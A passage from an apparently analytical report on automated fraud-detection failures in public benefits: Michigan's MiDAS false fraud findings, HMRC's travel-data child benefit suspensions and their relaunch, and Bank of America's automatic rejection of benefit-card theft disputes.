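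MiDAS then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. Neither explained why the agency thought the person had acted intentionally. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for repayment of the benefit, plus the penalty and interest. If they did not pay, it had their state and federal tax refunds intercepted, and if the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages. The penalty was twice the alleged overpayment if that was under $500, and four times if it was $500 or more. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

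Some mismatches came from the agency's own arithmetic. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes the case of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before losing his job in early February. According to a lawsuit, the agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and accused him of earning $723.62 a week while claiming benefits. Other mismatches were disagreements about why a job had ended. Anthony Paris, a lawyer whose legal centre assisted hundreds of the accused, told Undark that the system automatically accepted the employer's account. His client Carmelita Colvin received a bill for more than $13,000 because her employer had reported that she quit. At a hearing in late 2019, the employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

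Silence is evidence of fraud only if dishonest claimants are more likely to stay silent than honest ones. If 70% of each group fails to reply, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a missed deadline does not change the odds of fraud. Honest people had plenty of reasons not to reply. The questionnaire often went to an online account that most people checked only while receiving benefits, and MiDAS examined claims from as far back as 2007, so many of the accused had stopped claiming long before or had moved. The agency's old questionnaire included a warning that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding. The new one omitted it, against the advice of the agency's consultants.

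### Three reversal rates

The most often quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, applies to only part of its findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 cases that the system had marked as fraud. The computer alone had decided all the reviewed cases, and the state found no fraud in 20,965 of them.

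The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed about 28,000 cases that had some staff involvement. Partway through the review, its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported a reversal rate of 47.5%. The agency published the final figures that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

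| Reported | Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 (final) | Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| August 2017 (final) | Both groups together | 62,784 | 70% |

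The best figure for the reversal rate is therefore 85% for the computer-only findings and 70% for all the reviewed findings, or about 44,000 reversals. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 findings, which would imply at least 12,000 more reversals than the agency reported. If the first 22,427 cases all belong to the final computer-only group, the agency reversed roughly three-quarters of the rest of that group. The agency did not explain why the computer-only group nearly doubled in size while the group with staff involvement shrank by more than 5,000. It may have moved cases from the staff group to the computer-only group as well as finding new ones.

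A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency stated that in most reversals people had received benefits they were not due but had not intended fraud. They should not have received a fraud finding or its penalty, though some may still have owed a smaller debt. In other cases the agency couldn't tell. Findings based on averaged wages made up 72% of the reversals in the May figures. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency withdrew these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers would not do. A few of those people may have hidden earnings, and some of the 30% of findings that survived the review may have been wrong.

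The review is unusually valuable because it covered only people who had not appealed, and institutions seldom re-examine such cases. Another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had been settled on appeal.

### What staff involvement meant

The fall from 85% to 44% may not reflect the benefit of having a person in the process. The agency described the second group only as cases that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator "for further review or action", and the court files show that an employee might do very little.

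MiDAS recorded who had moved a case through each stage, using the word "batch" when the software had done it. In one plaintiff's file, an employee opened the cases and the software then moved them from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the findings. In another file, an employee typed in handwritten answers from two years earlier, and about four hours later the software closed the cases as fraud. A third file lists employees' names beside nearly every stage. Lawson's ruling does not place these files in either of the agency's two groups. It does establish that staff who made findings themselves used the same logic trees, so a missed deadline led to a fraud finding whether staff or software handled the case.

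No one assigned cases to the two groups at random, either. Investigators may have received the cases with fuller evidence, or those where the claimant had replied. Averaging may also have been more common in one group, and the agency reversed averaged cases almost by default. The comparison therefore can't show how many errors human judgement prevented. But referring cases to investigators was a poor safeguard, since the agency later withdrew about 9,900 findings from cases that had been referred.

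CSG Government Solutions, the consulting firm that advised on the project, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the software proposed. Even under that plan, accepting the software's decision would have been easier than rejecting it, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval only to reject it.

### Why appeals did not stop it

Judges noticed problems early. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation based on public records, quotes a decision of 29 April 2014 in which an administrative law judge blamed a fraud finding on "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The agency had the claimant's truthful report that he had quit his job, but MiDAS evidently did not use it. In July another judge wrote that the system could not read fact-finding information. A third explained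 in January 2015 that the agency stored claimants' faxed documents in a separate system that MiDAS could not read.

The automatic findings continued until 7 August 2015, so more than two-thirds of the period came after the first of these decisions. The computer-only findings averaged about 417 a week. If they came at a steady pace and 85% were wrongful throughout, then

417 findings a week × 66 weeks × 0.85 ≈ 23,400 wrongful findings

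after a judge had first blamed the software in writing. Each judge had the power to clear one claimant. The decisions also mostly concerned missing data, which was only one of several faults. An appeal over a lost fax would not have exposed the rule that treated silence as intent.

Many of the accused never reached a judge because they learned of the finding only when the agency took their tax refund, long after the 30-day appeal period had ended. Brian Russell, an electrician, lost $11,000 of his refund and then discovered that the agency wanted $22,000. Undark reports that he called "probably hundreds of times". State auditors found that about 90% of more than 260,000 calls to the agency in one month of 2014 went unanswered. Claimants accused of fraud also had no right to free legal representation until 2017.

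When people appealed, the agency sometimes abandoned the case at the last moment. In FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a lawyer complained that clients took time off work and advocates travelled to hearings, only to learn on arrival that the case was dismissed. Dismissal helped the client but left no ruling on the method, much as Australia's recalculation of Masterton's debt did. The backlog of appeals reached more than 26,000 in April 2015. The auditors also found that in appeals not involving fraud, judges had sided with the agency only 21% of the time. A running count of results would have shown the agency that its decisions had a general problem.

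### Clinics, reporters, auditors and a congressman

Legal clinics were better placed than judges to see a pattern because they kept hearing the same complaint. Lawyers at the Sugar Law Center in Detroit worked out the averaging rule and the preference for employers' accounts from their clients' files, and joined others in a federal lawsuit in 2015. Steve Gray, who ran the University of Michigan's unemployment clinic, co-wrote a letter to the Department of Labor explaining how the confusing forms led innocent people to incriminate themselves. FOX 17 and other local media reported on the accusations, and the state's Auditor General published a critical report in June 2015. Two months later the agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings. Kohl quotes the system's supplier recalling that officials suggested switching the system off only once the newspapers had made it a big enough issue.

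Ending the automatic findings did not help people who already had a fraud finding. Sander Levin, a Michigan member of Congress, pressed for a review, and the 93% result from the first batch gave him grounds to demand that the agency review every other case. Associated Press (2017) reported that the state reassigned the agency's director in January 2017. The full review ended two years after the automatic findings stopped. Some of the accused had faced prosecution as well as debt, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017, according to *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (Associated Press, 2017).

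### The penalty fund

Michigan had financial reasons to want more fraud findings. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that state auditors had criticised it for failing to collect fraud penalties for more than three years. CSG then advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences were so harsh. The firm also suggested removing questionnaire answers that led to a finding of no fraud, such as one attributing the overpayment to a mistake. Around the same time, the agency laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

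Penalties and interest went into a special fund. According to Michigan Public's *State review*, the fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, when the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Kohl, who taught at the Michigan clinic and has represented some of the accused, argues that the state was enriching itself with money it had no evidence anyone owed.

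The growth of the fund is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The agency refunded $20.8 million on reversed findings, less than a seventh of the $155 million, so most of the money seems to have come from other cases. The agency often collected nothing on a penalty, and in the May figures only 13% of the reversed cases involved a refund. CSG had recommended clearer questionnaires and review by an examiner, which should have reduced the number of findings. The evidence points to pressure to find and collect more, but it does not establish that anyone planned to profit from false accusations. Money may have mattered more after the launch, because wrongful penalties appeared in the accounts as income, while mistaken payments to claimants would have appeared as a loss. Managers therefore had little reason to investigate the penalties.

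### Refunds and the right to sue

The agency refunded people after its review without requiring them to appeal, but it still had to find them. In February 2019, the State of Michigan asked the public to help trace about 500 people who had not claimed their refunds (*State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019). The review also left about 18,700 findings in place. In March 2020, the director of the University of Michigan clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing nearly 20,000 people, who may largely be the people subject to those findings. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency still treated a finding as final if the person had not appealed within 30 days, even if they had never received the notice.

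A refund did not undo the other harm. Russell went bankrupt, skipped some of his diabetes treatment and moved into a friend's basement. A county sheriff's office turned Colvin down for a job because of the fraud charge and the debt. A judge did not dismiss her case until early 2020.

A lawsuit by Grant Bauserman determined whether people could claim damages for such losses. The agency had told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested online before the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. He sued on 9 September 2015. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings void, and it later returned his money. The state then argued that he had sued too late, and won on that point in 2017. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against the state, holding that the six-month limit ran from the seizure of property rather than from the original notice. If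 the limit had run from the notice, it could have expired before people knew they had a debt.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people can sue the state for money when it violates their rights under the state constitution, unless the constitution gives enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The state argued that the unemployment law's own procedures were an adequate remedy. The majority disagreed because Bauserman was challenging the use of MiDAS to take property without a fair process, and an appeal about one person's benefits could not settle that. Two of the dissenters argued that only the legislature may create a right to damages. The parties settled before a trial could decide whether the allegations were true.

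A court approved the settlement in January 2024, eight years and four months after Bauserman sued. It paid $20 million to about 3,000 people, according to Carr, which is about $6,700 each before any legal fees. The settlement reached fewer than one in twelve of the nearly 40,000 people whose fraud findings the state had reversed, because the agency never collected anything from many of them and others may have missed the six-month limit.

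### Suing the suppliers

In 2017, Cahoo and other claimants sued agency staff and the private companies behind the system in federal court. FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, replied that it had only coded the agency's rules, and CSG said it had no power to set them. Agency witnesses confirmed that the agency controlled the logic trees, but the evidence conflicted on who had drafted the forms. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held that both companies had worked so closely with the state that claimants could sue them for constitutional violations, as if they were part of the government. Their staff had used state email addresses and worked alongside agency employees.

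By then, Lawson had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, which left a handful of individual claims with facts that were awkward for the plaintiffs. Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails, and another plaintiff conceded that she had misreported her wages, though by mistake. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to the last two agency supervisors in the case. It reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had lost property only months or years after the notices, with several chances to appeal in between, and that no earlier case clearly made this unlawful. The plaintiffs said they had not known about the findings during that time. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending in June 2023.

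### The system since 2015

The agency kept MiDAS for other work but required trained staff to make fraud findings. A federal settlement in early 2017 confirmed the change, and Michigan's legislature then banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identified. It also cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%, which Kohl notes is still among the highest in the country.

Michigan is now replacing the software with a system called MiUI, built by the consulting firm Deloitte at an estimated cost of $78 million. The tax functions are already live, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *MiUI Unemployment Update*. The Detroit Regional Chamber's *Michigan Sets Nov. 9 Launch for New Unemployment System* (2026) gives 9 November 2026 as the scheduled date for moving benefits to MiUI.

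## Britain's child benefit suspensions based on travel data, and the relaunch at 50 cases a week

In August 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), began suspending child benefit based on travel records. It stopped after three months, whereas Michigan took almost two years to stop its automatic fraud findings and Australia took more than four to stop Robodebt. In those three months HMRC suspended 23,794 claims, most of them from families entitled to the money. Suspensions rose from about 300 a week to more than 5,000, and over 90% of the total came in the last seven weeks.

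The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament. HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 at 50 cases a week, so it has now run much the same data match at both a high and a low rate of decisions.

### Matching benefit claims against flights

About 6.9 million families receive child benefit, which pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further one. Claimants must generally live in the UK. After the first claim, HMRC may have no contact with a family until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years if the family moves abroad without reporting it. HMRC estimates that fraud and error of all kinds cost £270 million a year, or 2% of spending on the benefit.

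The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, receives passenger details from airlines. HMRC sends it claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers, and the Home Office returns a list of those who appear to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

These records are weak evidence that someone has emigrated. Airlines submit passenger details before departure, so a person who cancels a trip at the last minute still appears to have left. The 2025 match used only flight records, so anyone who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared to be still abroad. So did people from Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border, where there are no passport checks. Some travel records were wrong or belonged to someone else. The Home Office had told HMRC that the data could not establish where a person lived and were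 only a starting point for enquiries.

The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes two people affected. A Belfast mother it calls Maria flew to Italy for a short break in May 2025 and returned through Dublin. HMRC stopped her benefit and wrote that it had "no record of your return". Simon Pilbrow, who works at Tesco and lives near London, took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying from and back to Heathrow. Two years later, HMRC told him the same thing. He said he was "absolutely raging at having to prove that I live in my own country".

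### Three changes after the pilot

The law under which the Home Office shares the data requires a pilot. HMRC ran one between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, which produced 4,262 matches. Staff removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced officers then checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, for signs that claimants still had a job in Britain, and removed another 527. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It found 61% ineligible.

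HMRC considered this a strong result because its other child benefit enquiries found fraud or error in about 50% of cases. It took the result as support for suspending payments before asking any questions. But the result also means that 39% of the pilot's suspensions were wrongful, which was about 33 families a week when the pilot was suspending only about 85 claims a week.

HMRC then changed the process in three ways before expanding it.

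HMRC moved the PAYE check from the start of the process to the end, after the suspension. HM Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says HMRC did this "to streamline the process". HMRC told the auditors that it had judged payroll records too complicated for its temporary staff to interpret. It said it had brought in temporary staff because the experienced officers it planned to use from another benefit were not available in time.

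HMRC also replaced the pilot's 14-question form with a 73-question one for travellers to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It had learned from the pilot that it needed more information to identify people who had moved there but kept their right to child benefit under the treaty on Britain's departure from the EU. But it sent the form to everyone who had travelled to those countries, including British families back from a holiday. HMRC thinks they made up most of the cases, though it cannot say how many there were. It had not tested the new form or shown it to its own customer service specialists.

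The third change was accidental. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the Home Office's new data covered five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants matched had stayed about the same. This is surprising, since a longer period should include more trips with no recorded return. The longer period brought in old holidays such as Pilbrow's and made HMRC more likely to question a claim for a child born after the supposed absence.

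Staff agreed the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. The cross-government board that oversees data sharing was then considering the results of the pilot, and final approval came in July. HMRC did not tell the board about the changes, and the rules did not clearly require it to, because the board's job was to examine the data sharing, not how HMRC later used the data. The board therefore approved the expansion on evidence from a process that HMRC had already decided to change. No single senior official was responsible for the whole programme, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the changes.

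The pilot could have revealed the Northern Ireland problem. When MPs asked why HMRC had missed it, a senior official, Jonathan Athow, suggested that the pilot had been too small, with probably only 140 cases from Northern Ireland, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. In the rollout, 90% of the Northern Irish claimants whom HMRC investigated were eligible. At a similar rate in the pilot, about 126 of the 140 would have been eligible, compared with about 55 at the overall rate. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The PAYE check may have narrowed it in the pilot, but the Northern Irish results would still have been worth checking separately.

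HMRC says that staff made each decision to open an enquiry, suspend a payment or end a claim. Only the matching was automated. But the staff who suspended payments no longer had the most useful evidence against a match. A few early checks remained, such as whether the claimant had died or was a government employee posted abroad, but these removed just 5% of matches. Most suspensions were based on the travel data alone, although the Home Office had warned against using it that way.

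### From about 300 cases a week to 5,240

The National Audit Office publishes weekly figures for the rollout. An enquiry is active from the day it opens until HMRC closes it.

| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls as % of active enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 219 | 219 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 August | 431 | 646 | 14 | 2 |
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10 |
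| 18 August | 300 | 1,107 | 102 | 9 |
| 25 August | 240 | 1,325 | 87 | 7 |
| 1 September | 229 | 1,534 | 74 | 5 |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8 |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4 |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 8 |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13 |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 12 |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13 |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13 |
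| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16 |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 19 |

The peak was about 60 times the pilot's average. The number of Robodebt letters had also multiplied once the department stopped investigating each case first, but HMRC's expansion was faster, taking weeks rather than months.

According to another ministerial answer, *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), HMRC learned in mid-October that dropping the PAYE check had drawn in the wrong people, so detection took about eleven weeks. The busiest week of the rollout came next. HMRC decided to restore the check on 29 October and stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. The auditors credit it with making changes within two to four weeks of problems emerging, which is quick compared with Michigan or Australia. At 5,000 cases a week, though, even a short delay affects thousands of families, and HMRC opened almost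 6,000 enquiries from 20 October onwards. More than 14,000 matches were still waiting when it stopped, so stopping then spared many others.

HMRC corrected many suspensions in bulk by training the new staff to carry out a simplified PAYE check, which it ran on every open case by 14 November. It restored and backdated 5,327 payments without the families having to do anything. The training suggests that in May HMRC had an option other than using experienced officers or doing no check at all. Other claimants could now confirm by telephone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents, and those who had not replied got four more weeks.

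### How many suspensions were wrongful

By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 8,829 claimants as eligible, in addition to the 5,327 it had cleared through PAYE. Together they made up 59% of the 23,794 suspended claims. HMRC had found 38% ineligible, and 3% were unresolved. In a statement, the National Audit Office refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants who lost payments, but this apparently leaves out those cleared by the PAYE check. The most recent figures, from a letter to Parliament by HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026), are about 14,400 eligible claimants and 9,300 ineligible ones (39%).

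HMRC says the share of claimants found ineligible was lower than in the pilot because people could confirm their eligibility by telephone. Telling someone on the phone that you live in Britain is easier than proving it with bank statements, so some ineligible people may have kept their benefit. If the pilot's rate of 61% held for the 18,467 claimants left after the PAYE check, about 11,260 were ineligible, rather than the 9,010 HMRC found. Counting the additional 2,250 or so people as ineligible lowers the wrongful share of suspensions from 59% to 50%, so about half were wrongful even if HMRC's explanation accounts for the entire gap.

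The figures may also be wrong in the other direction, because HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply. The number of ineligible cases rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, after the extra four weeks had run out, which suggests that many of these claimants had never answered. A failure to reply is better evidence here than it was in Michigan, where many of the accused had stopped claiming long before, because a British family that loses a current benefit will usually notice the missing money and call. Some won't, and by July the ineligible total had fallen by about 300 as HMRC reconsidered cases.

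Removing the PAYE check explains only some of the wrongful suspensions. If HMRC had run the check first and cleared the same 5,327 people, it would still have suspended 8,829 eligible claimants, or 48% of the remaining cases. The check might have cleared more people than that, since some people with jobs had probably cleared themselves by telephone before staff reached their files. But even with the pilot's safeguards, using the travel data at this volume would have led to thousands of wrongful suspensions.

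Northern Ireland had the worst results, with 744 of its 826 claimants eligible. HMRC had earlier put the number of cases there at 346, but corrected it to about 800 in March 2026 after finding recording errors, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The same review lowered HMRC's January count of 17,000 eligible people nationally.

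### If the weekly rate had stayed low

In the seven weeks before the expansion in mid-September, HMRC opened an average of 286 enquiries a week. Suppose a rate limit had kept enquiries at that level for the next seven weeks, with the same faulty process and 59% wrongful share.

| From 15 September to the stop | Enquiries | Wrongful suspensions at 59% |
|---|---|---|
| Held at 286 a week | about 2,000 | about 1,180 |
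| What HMRC did | about 22,170 | about 13,080 |

The second row is slightly too high, because HMRC opened about 370 of the last enquiries without suspending payments. Leaving these out gives about 12,860 wrongful suspensions, still eleven times as many as under the limit.

HMRC became aware of the fault because calls rose sharply and newspapers and MPs took an interest. A tenth as many suspensions would have led to fewer calls and less news, so the faulty process might have run for longer. To do as much damage, a process limited to 286 cases a week would have had to continue for about a year and a half, until early 2027. That is possible, as Australia's unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments show, so someone still has to look for the fault.

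HMRC could have looked at calls as a share of active enquiries. In the week of 11 August it received 85 calls, a small number for a department that serves millions of families. But they amounted to 10% of active enquiries, not far below the 13% of mid-October, when there were 2,156 calls. The ratio was high two months before the number of calls caused alarm, and it can be used even when a rollout is small.

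The ratio of calls to active enquiries is a rough signal. It fell to 4% in mid-September, when 1,438 new cases entered the total before many of the claimants could have received a letter and called. Dividing each week's calls by the previous week's active enquiries largely removes this effect. This adjusted ratio was about 8% in the week of 15 September, 13% a week later and 22% in the week of 29 September. If HMRC had stopped at the end of that week, it would have avoided about 14,200 suspensions, roughly 8,400 of them wrongful.

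Whether a 10% call rate in August should have caused concern depends on the normal rate. Ineligible people also call, as do people who want more time and repeat callers. HMRC tracked calls but had no target or threshold for them, and it expected more calls as the work grew. A comparison with the pilot would have helped. HMRC also watched the total number of complaints about child benefit, which did not rise. Statistical tests on complaints can work better than a simple ratio, but the call figures alone justified pulling some August files and checking them against PAYE. At the rate HMRC later found, about 22 in 100 would have shown a current British job.

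A rate limit also costs money, because ineligible people keep receiving payments for longer. At 286 cases a week, HMRC would have found about 7,700 fewer ineligible claimants by the end of October. Families on child benefit have 1.7 children on average and receive about £39.50 a week, so paying those 7,700 claimants would have cost roughly £300,000 for each week of delay. A ten-week delay would have cost £3 million, or 5% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates it saved through the rollout. HMRC might have recovered some of that £3 million later.

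### What the savings estimate leaves out

HMRC expected the travel data checks to save £366 million over five years. It calculated a return of about £14 for every £1 it spent on the checks and some smaller measures. The British government usually expects at least £3 from work of this kind. These figures include the payments HMRC avoids and its own costs, but not the time and trouble of families who had to prove where they lived.

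HMRC's assessment had predicted beforehand that eligible people would face a "small additional administrational burden" and make up less than 1% of recipients. The second prediction was correct, since 23,794 is about 0.3% of 6.9 million, but that percentage doesn't measure how much each of them would have to do. Besides answering the 73 questions, a traveller to Europe had to supply tickets for the return journey, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a patient summary from a doctor.

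Including the value of people's time would hardly change the programme's return. Even if each of the 8,829 people whom HMRC did not clear through PAYE spent ten hours on the matter, at £15 an hour, the total would be £1.3 million. A programme can therefore have an excellent overall return and still include steps that are not worth the harm they cause, so it is better to assess what each step adds.

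HMRC suspended payments in the same letter that asked for evidence, rather than a month later. Assuming families of average size, the extra month of suspension would have withheld about £2.5 million from the 14,400 eligible claimants and £1.6 million from the 9,300 ineligible ones. HMRC later repaid the eligible families, so by this estimate the government gained £1.6 million, less than 3% of the estimated savings. Meanwhile, more than 14,000 families went without money they were owed. HMRC cannot say how long they waited on average. It had completed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so some claimants whose payments stopped in the autumn were still waiting at Christmas.

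By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about one in 280 of the eligible claimants. The average payment was about £63. HMRC offered compensation to anyone who could show financial loss or distress, and it cites the small total and the low number of complaints as signs that claimants' experience was better than the publicity suggested. But it also told the auditors that compensation mainly follows complaints, and a family that has just spent weeks gathering papers to recover its benefit may not want to start a second claim for £63. By February HMRC had also handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout, nearly one for every suspended claim.

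### The relaunch

HMRC now writes to claimants and gives them a month to reply before it suspends payments. If they don't reply, it suspends the payments and allows another month before making a final decision. Many people miss letters, so the suspension serves as a second warning to anyone who checks their bank account, while there is still time to respond. Claimants who answer the letter should lose no money.

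The department also restored the PAYE check at the start of the process, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland. It now sends a 15-question form first, and sends the original 73-question form only to people who may have rights under the EU treaty. Since April, claimants have been able to submit evidence online. As The Detail points out, the PAYE check cannot help people who are self-employed or living on benefits. Some of them will therefore still get letters because of gaps in the travel records.

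HMRC began with a limit of 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. Staff telephoned claimants to find out whether they understood the new forms. HMRC raised the limit to 100 a week in the second half of April. Even if the new process had been as faulty as the first, 50 cases a week would have produced about 30 wrongful decisions a week, compared with about 3,100 in the week of 20 October.

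A permanent limit of 100 enquiries a week would give up most of the expected savings. The five-year estimate was based on HMRC identifying 75,000 ineligible claims, or 15,000 a year. If half of all enquiries identify an ineligible claim, HMRC would need to make about 580 a week to reach that number. At 100 a week, it would identify about 2,600 ineligible claims a year. But the October peak was about nine times the 580 a week needed, so HMRC could have met its long-term target without ever working at the October rate.

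HMRC has since ended the limit and moved the checks into what Marks calls "a controlled business-as-usual process". It had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July 2026. If it kept to 100 a week until the end of June, when the trial phase was due to finish, it must have opened nearly 700 a week in July. That would be more than twice the rate of August 2025, though each claimant now has a month to answer before losing any money.

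Only about 650 of the new cases had closed by then, and almost half of those claimants were ineligible. Marks compares this favourably with 39% in the first rollout. Most of the improvement probably comes from the PAYE check, because 49% of the claimants it did not clear in the first rollout were ineligible. The extra travel records and other exclusions have not yet visibly raised the figure, but they may as more cases close, since eligible people tend to answer first. In the first rollout, the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% at the end of December 2025 to about 40% later. For now, roughly half of the people who receive a letter seem to be entitled to their benefit.

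The slower start has already reduced the expected savings. HMRC had assumed £128 million from the first year's work, more than twice what the first rollout achieved. Marks now expects the five-year total to fall short of the roughly £350 million announced in 2024, but does not say by how much. To limit the loss, HMRC proposes to lengthen the period in which it looks for absences, restoring one of the three changes of 2025. This time it plans to exclude absences that ended before the claim began, and to avoid investigating people twice for the same trip. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most other British benefits, is considering using the travel data too. Many of its claimants depend on those payments for food and rent, so an unannounced suspension could harm them more than losing child benefit would.

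Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, called the first rollout "cavalier" (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*). A separate inquiry by the Public Accounts Committee, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), took written evidence until 3 July and planned to question senior HMRC officials about how government should manage the risks of new anti-fraud methods. The inquiry does not appear to have reported yet.

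## Bank of America's fraud filter: rejected payment disputes and frozen benefit cards

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 American states on prepaid debit cards. Between September 2020 and June 2021, it automatically rejected about 188,000 reports of stolen money from cardholders. That averages 5,200 rejections a week for more than eight months, a rate that HMRC reached only in its busiest week. The bank also froze many of the accounts, so someone who reported a theft could lose access to the rest of their benefits.

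These findings come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that polices how banks treat their customers. Bank of America agreed to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) without admitting or denying the findings. A class action in California has since produced evidence from the bank's staff, though the court has blacked out much of it.

### What a bank owes a customer who reports a theft

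The Electronic Fund Transfer Act requires an American bank to investigate in good faith when a customer reports that someone else has taken money from a debit account. The bank must at least review its own records. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs’ Motion for Class Certification* (2025), the bank has to show that the customer authorised the payment, so the customer doesn't have to prove the theft.

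The bank has 10 business days to decide. It can take up to 45 calendar days if it puts the disputed sum back in the account within those 10 business days. The customer can spend this provisional credit, but the bank can take it back if it later finds that the payment was genuine. The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for debit purchases in shops, payments made outside the country and payments in the first 30 days after an account's first deposit. A withdrawal from a cash machine in a shop doesn't count as a shop purchase.

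The process worked for Kuang Ting Chong. On 20 July 2020 he reported a $1,000 withdrawal from a cash machine in a city he didn't normally use. The bank gave him a provisional credit about ten days later and made it permanent on 2 September, 44 days after his report.

A chargeback is a separate process under the card network's rules, and the merchant can contest it. The Act applies whether or not the bank can recover the money through a chargeback. This matters most for cash withdrawals, because there is no merchant to charge and the bank usually has to pay for the refund itself.

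### Three indicators in place of an investigation

Until late September 2020, bank staff handling a dispute could compare the location of the payment with the customer's home and habits, look at footage from the bank's cash machines, and contact the customer. Disputes surged that summer. From 28 September, the bank ran them through a new filter with three indicators. If a dispute met any one of them, the bank automatically concluded that nothing was wrong and sent a form letter closing the claim.

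The filter was a crude fixed rule. Its first indicator covered payments made with a PIN where the customer said that someone had compromised the PIN. The court found that, in practice, every disputed cash-machine withdrawal met this indicator. Because it flagged all true and all false reports of cash theft, it couldn't separate them, and its likelihood ratio among those reports was 1.

The benefit cards had magnetic stripes and no chips, and thieves can copy a stripe and record the PIN at a tampered machine. So a correct PIN did not prove that the cardholder had made the transaction, though the bank may have reasoned that only the cardholder should know it. The bank had put chips in its ordinary debit cards since 2014, but says its contract with California did not provide for them on the benefit cards.

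J. Michael Willrich reported 27 payments totalling $5,083.75, including three cash withdrawals in Washington State, more than 1,200 miles from his home in San Diego. The old process could have caught this by comparing locations, but the bank rejected his claim within one business day. He said that when he got through again on 9 November, an employee told him that baseless denials were a known problem and that no human had looked at his claim. If the bank rejected disputes at a steady pace, about five-sixths of the rejections came after that conversation.

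Managers were warned even earlier, in an internal presentation from September 2020, that establishing fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, before the launch that the filter would reject valid claims.

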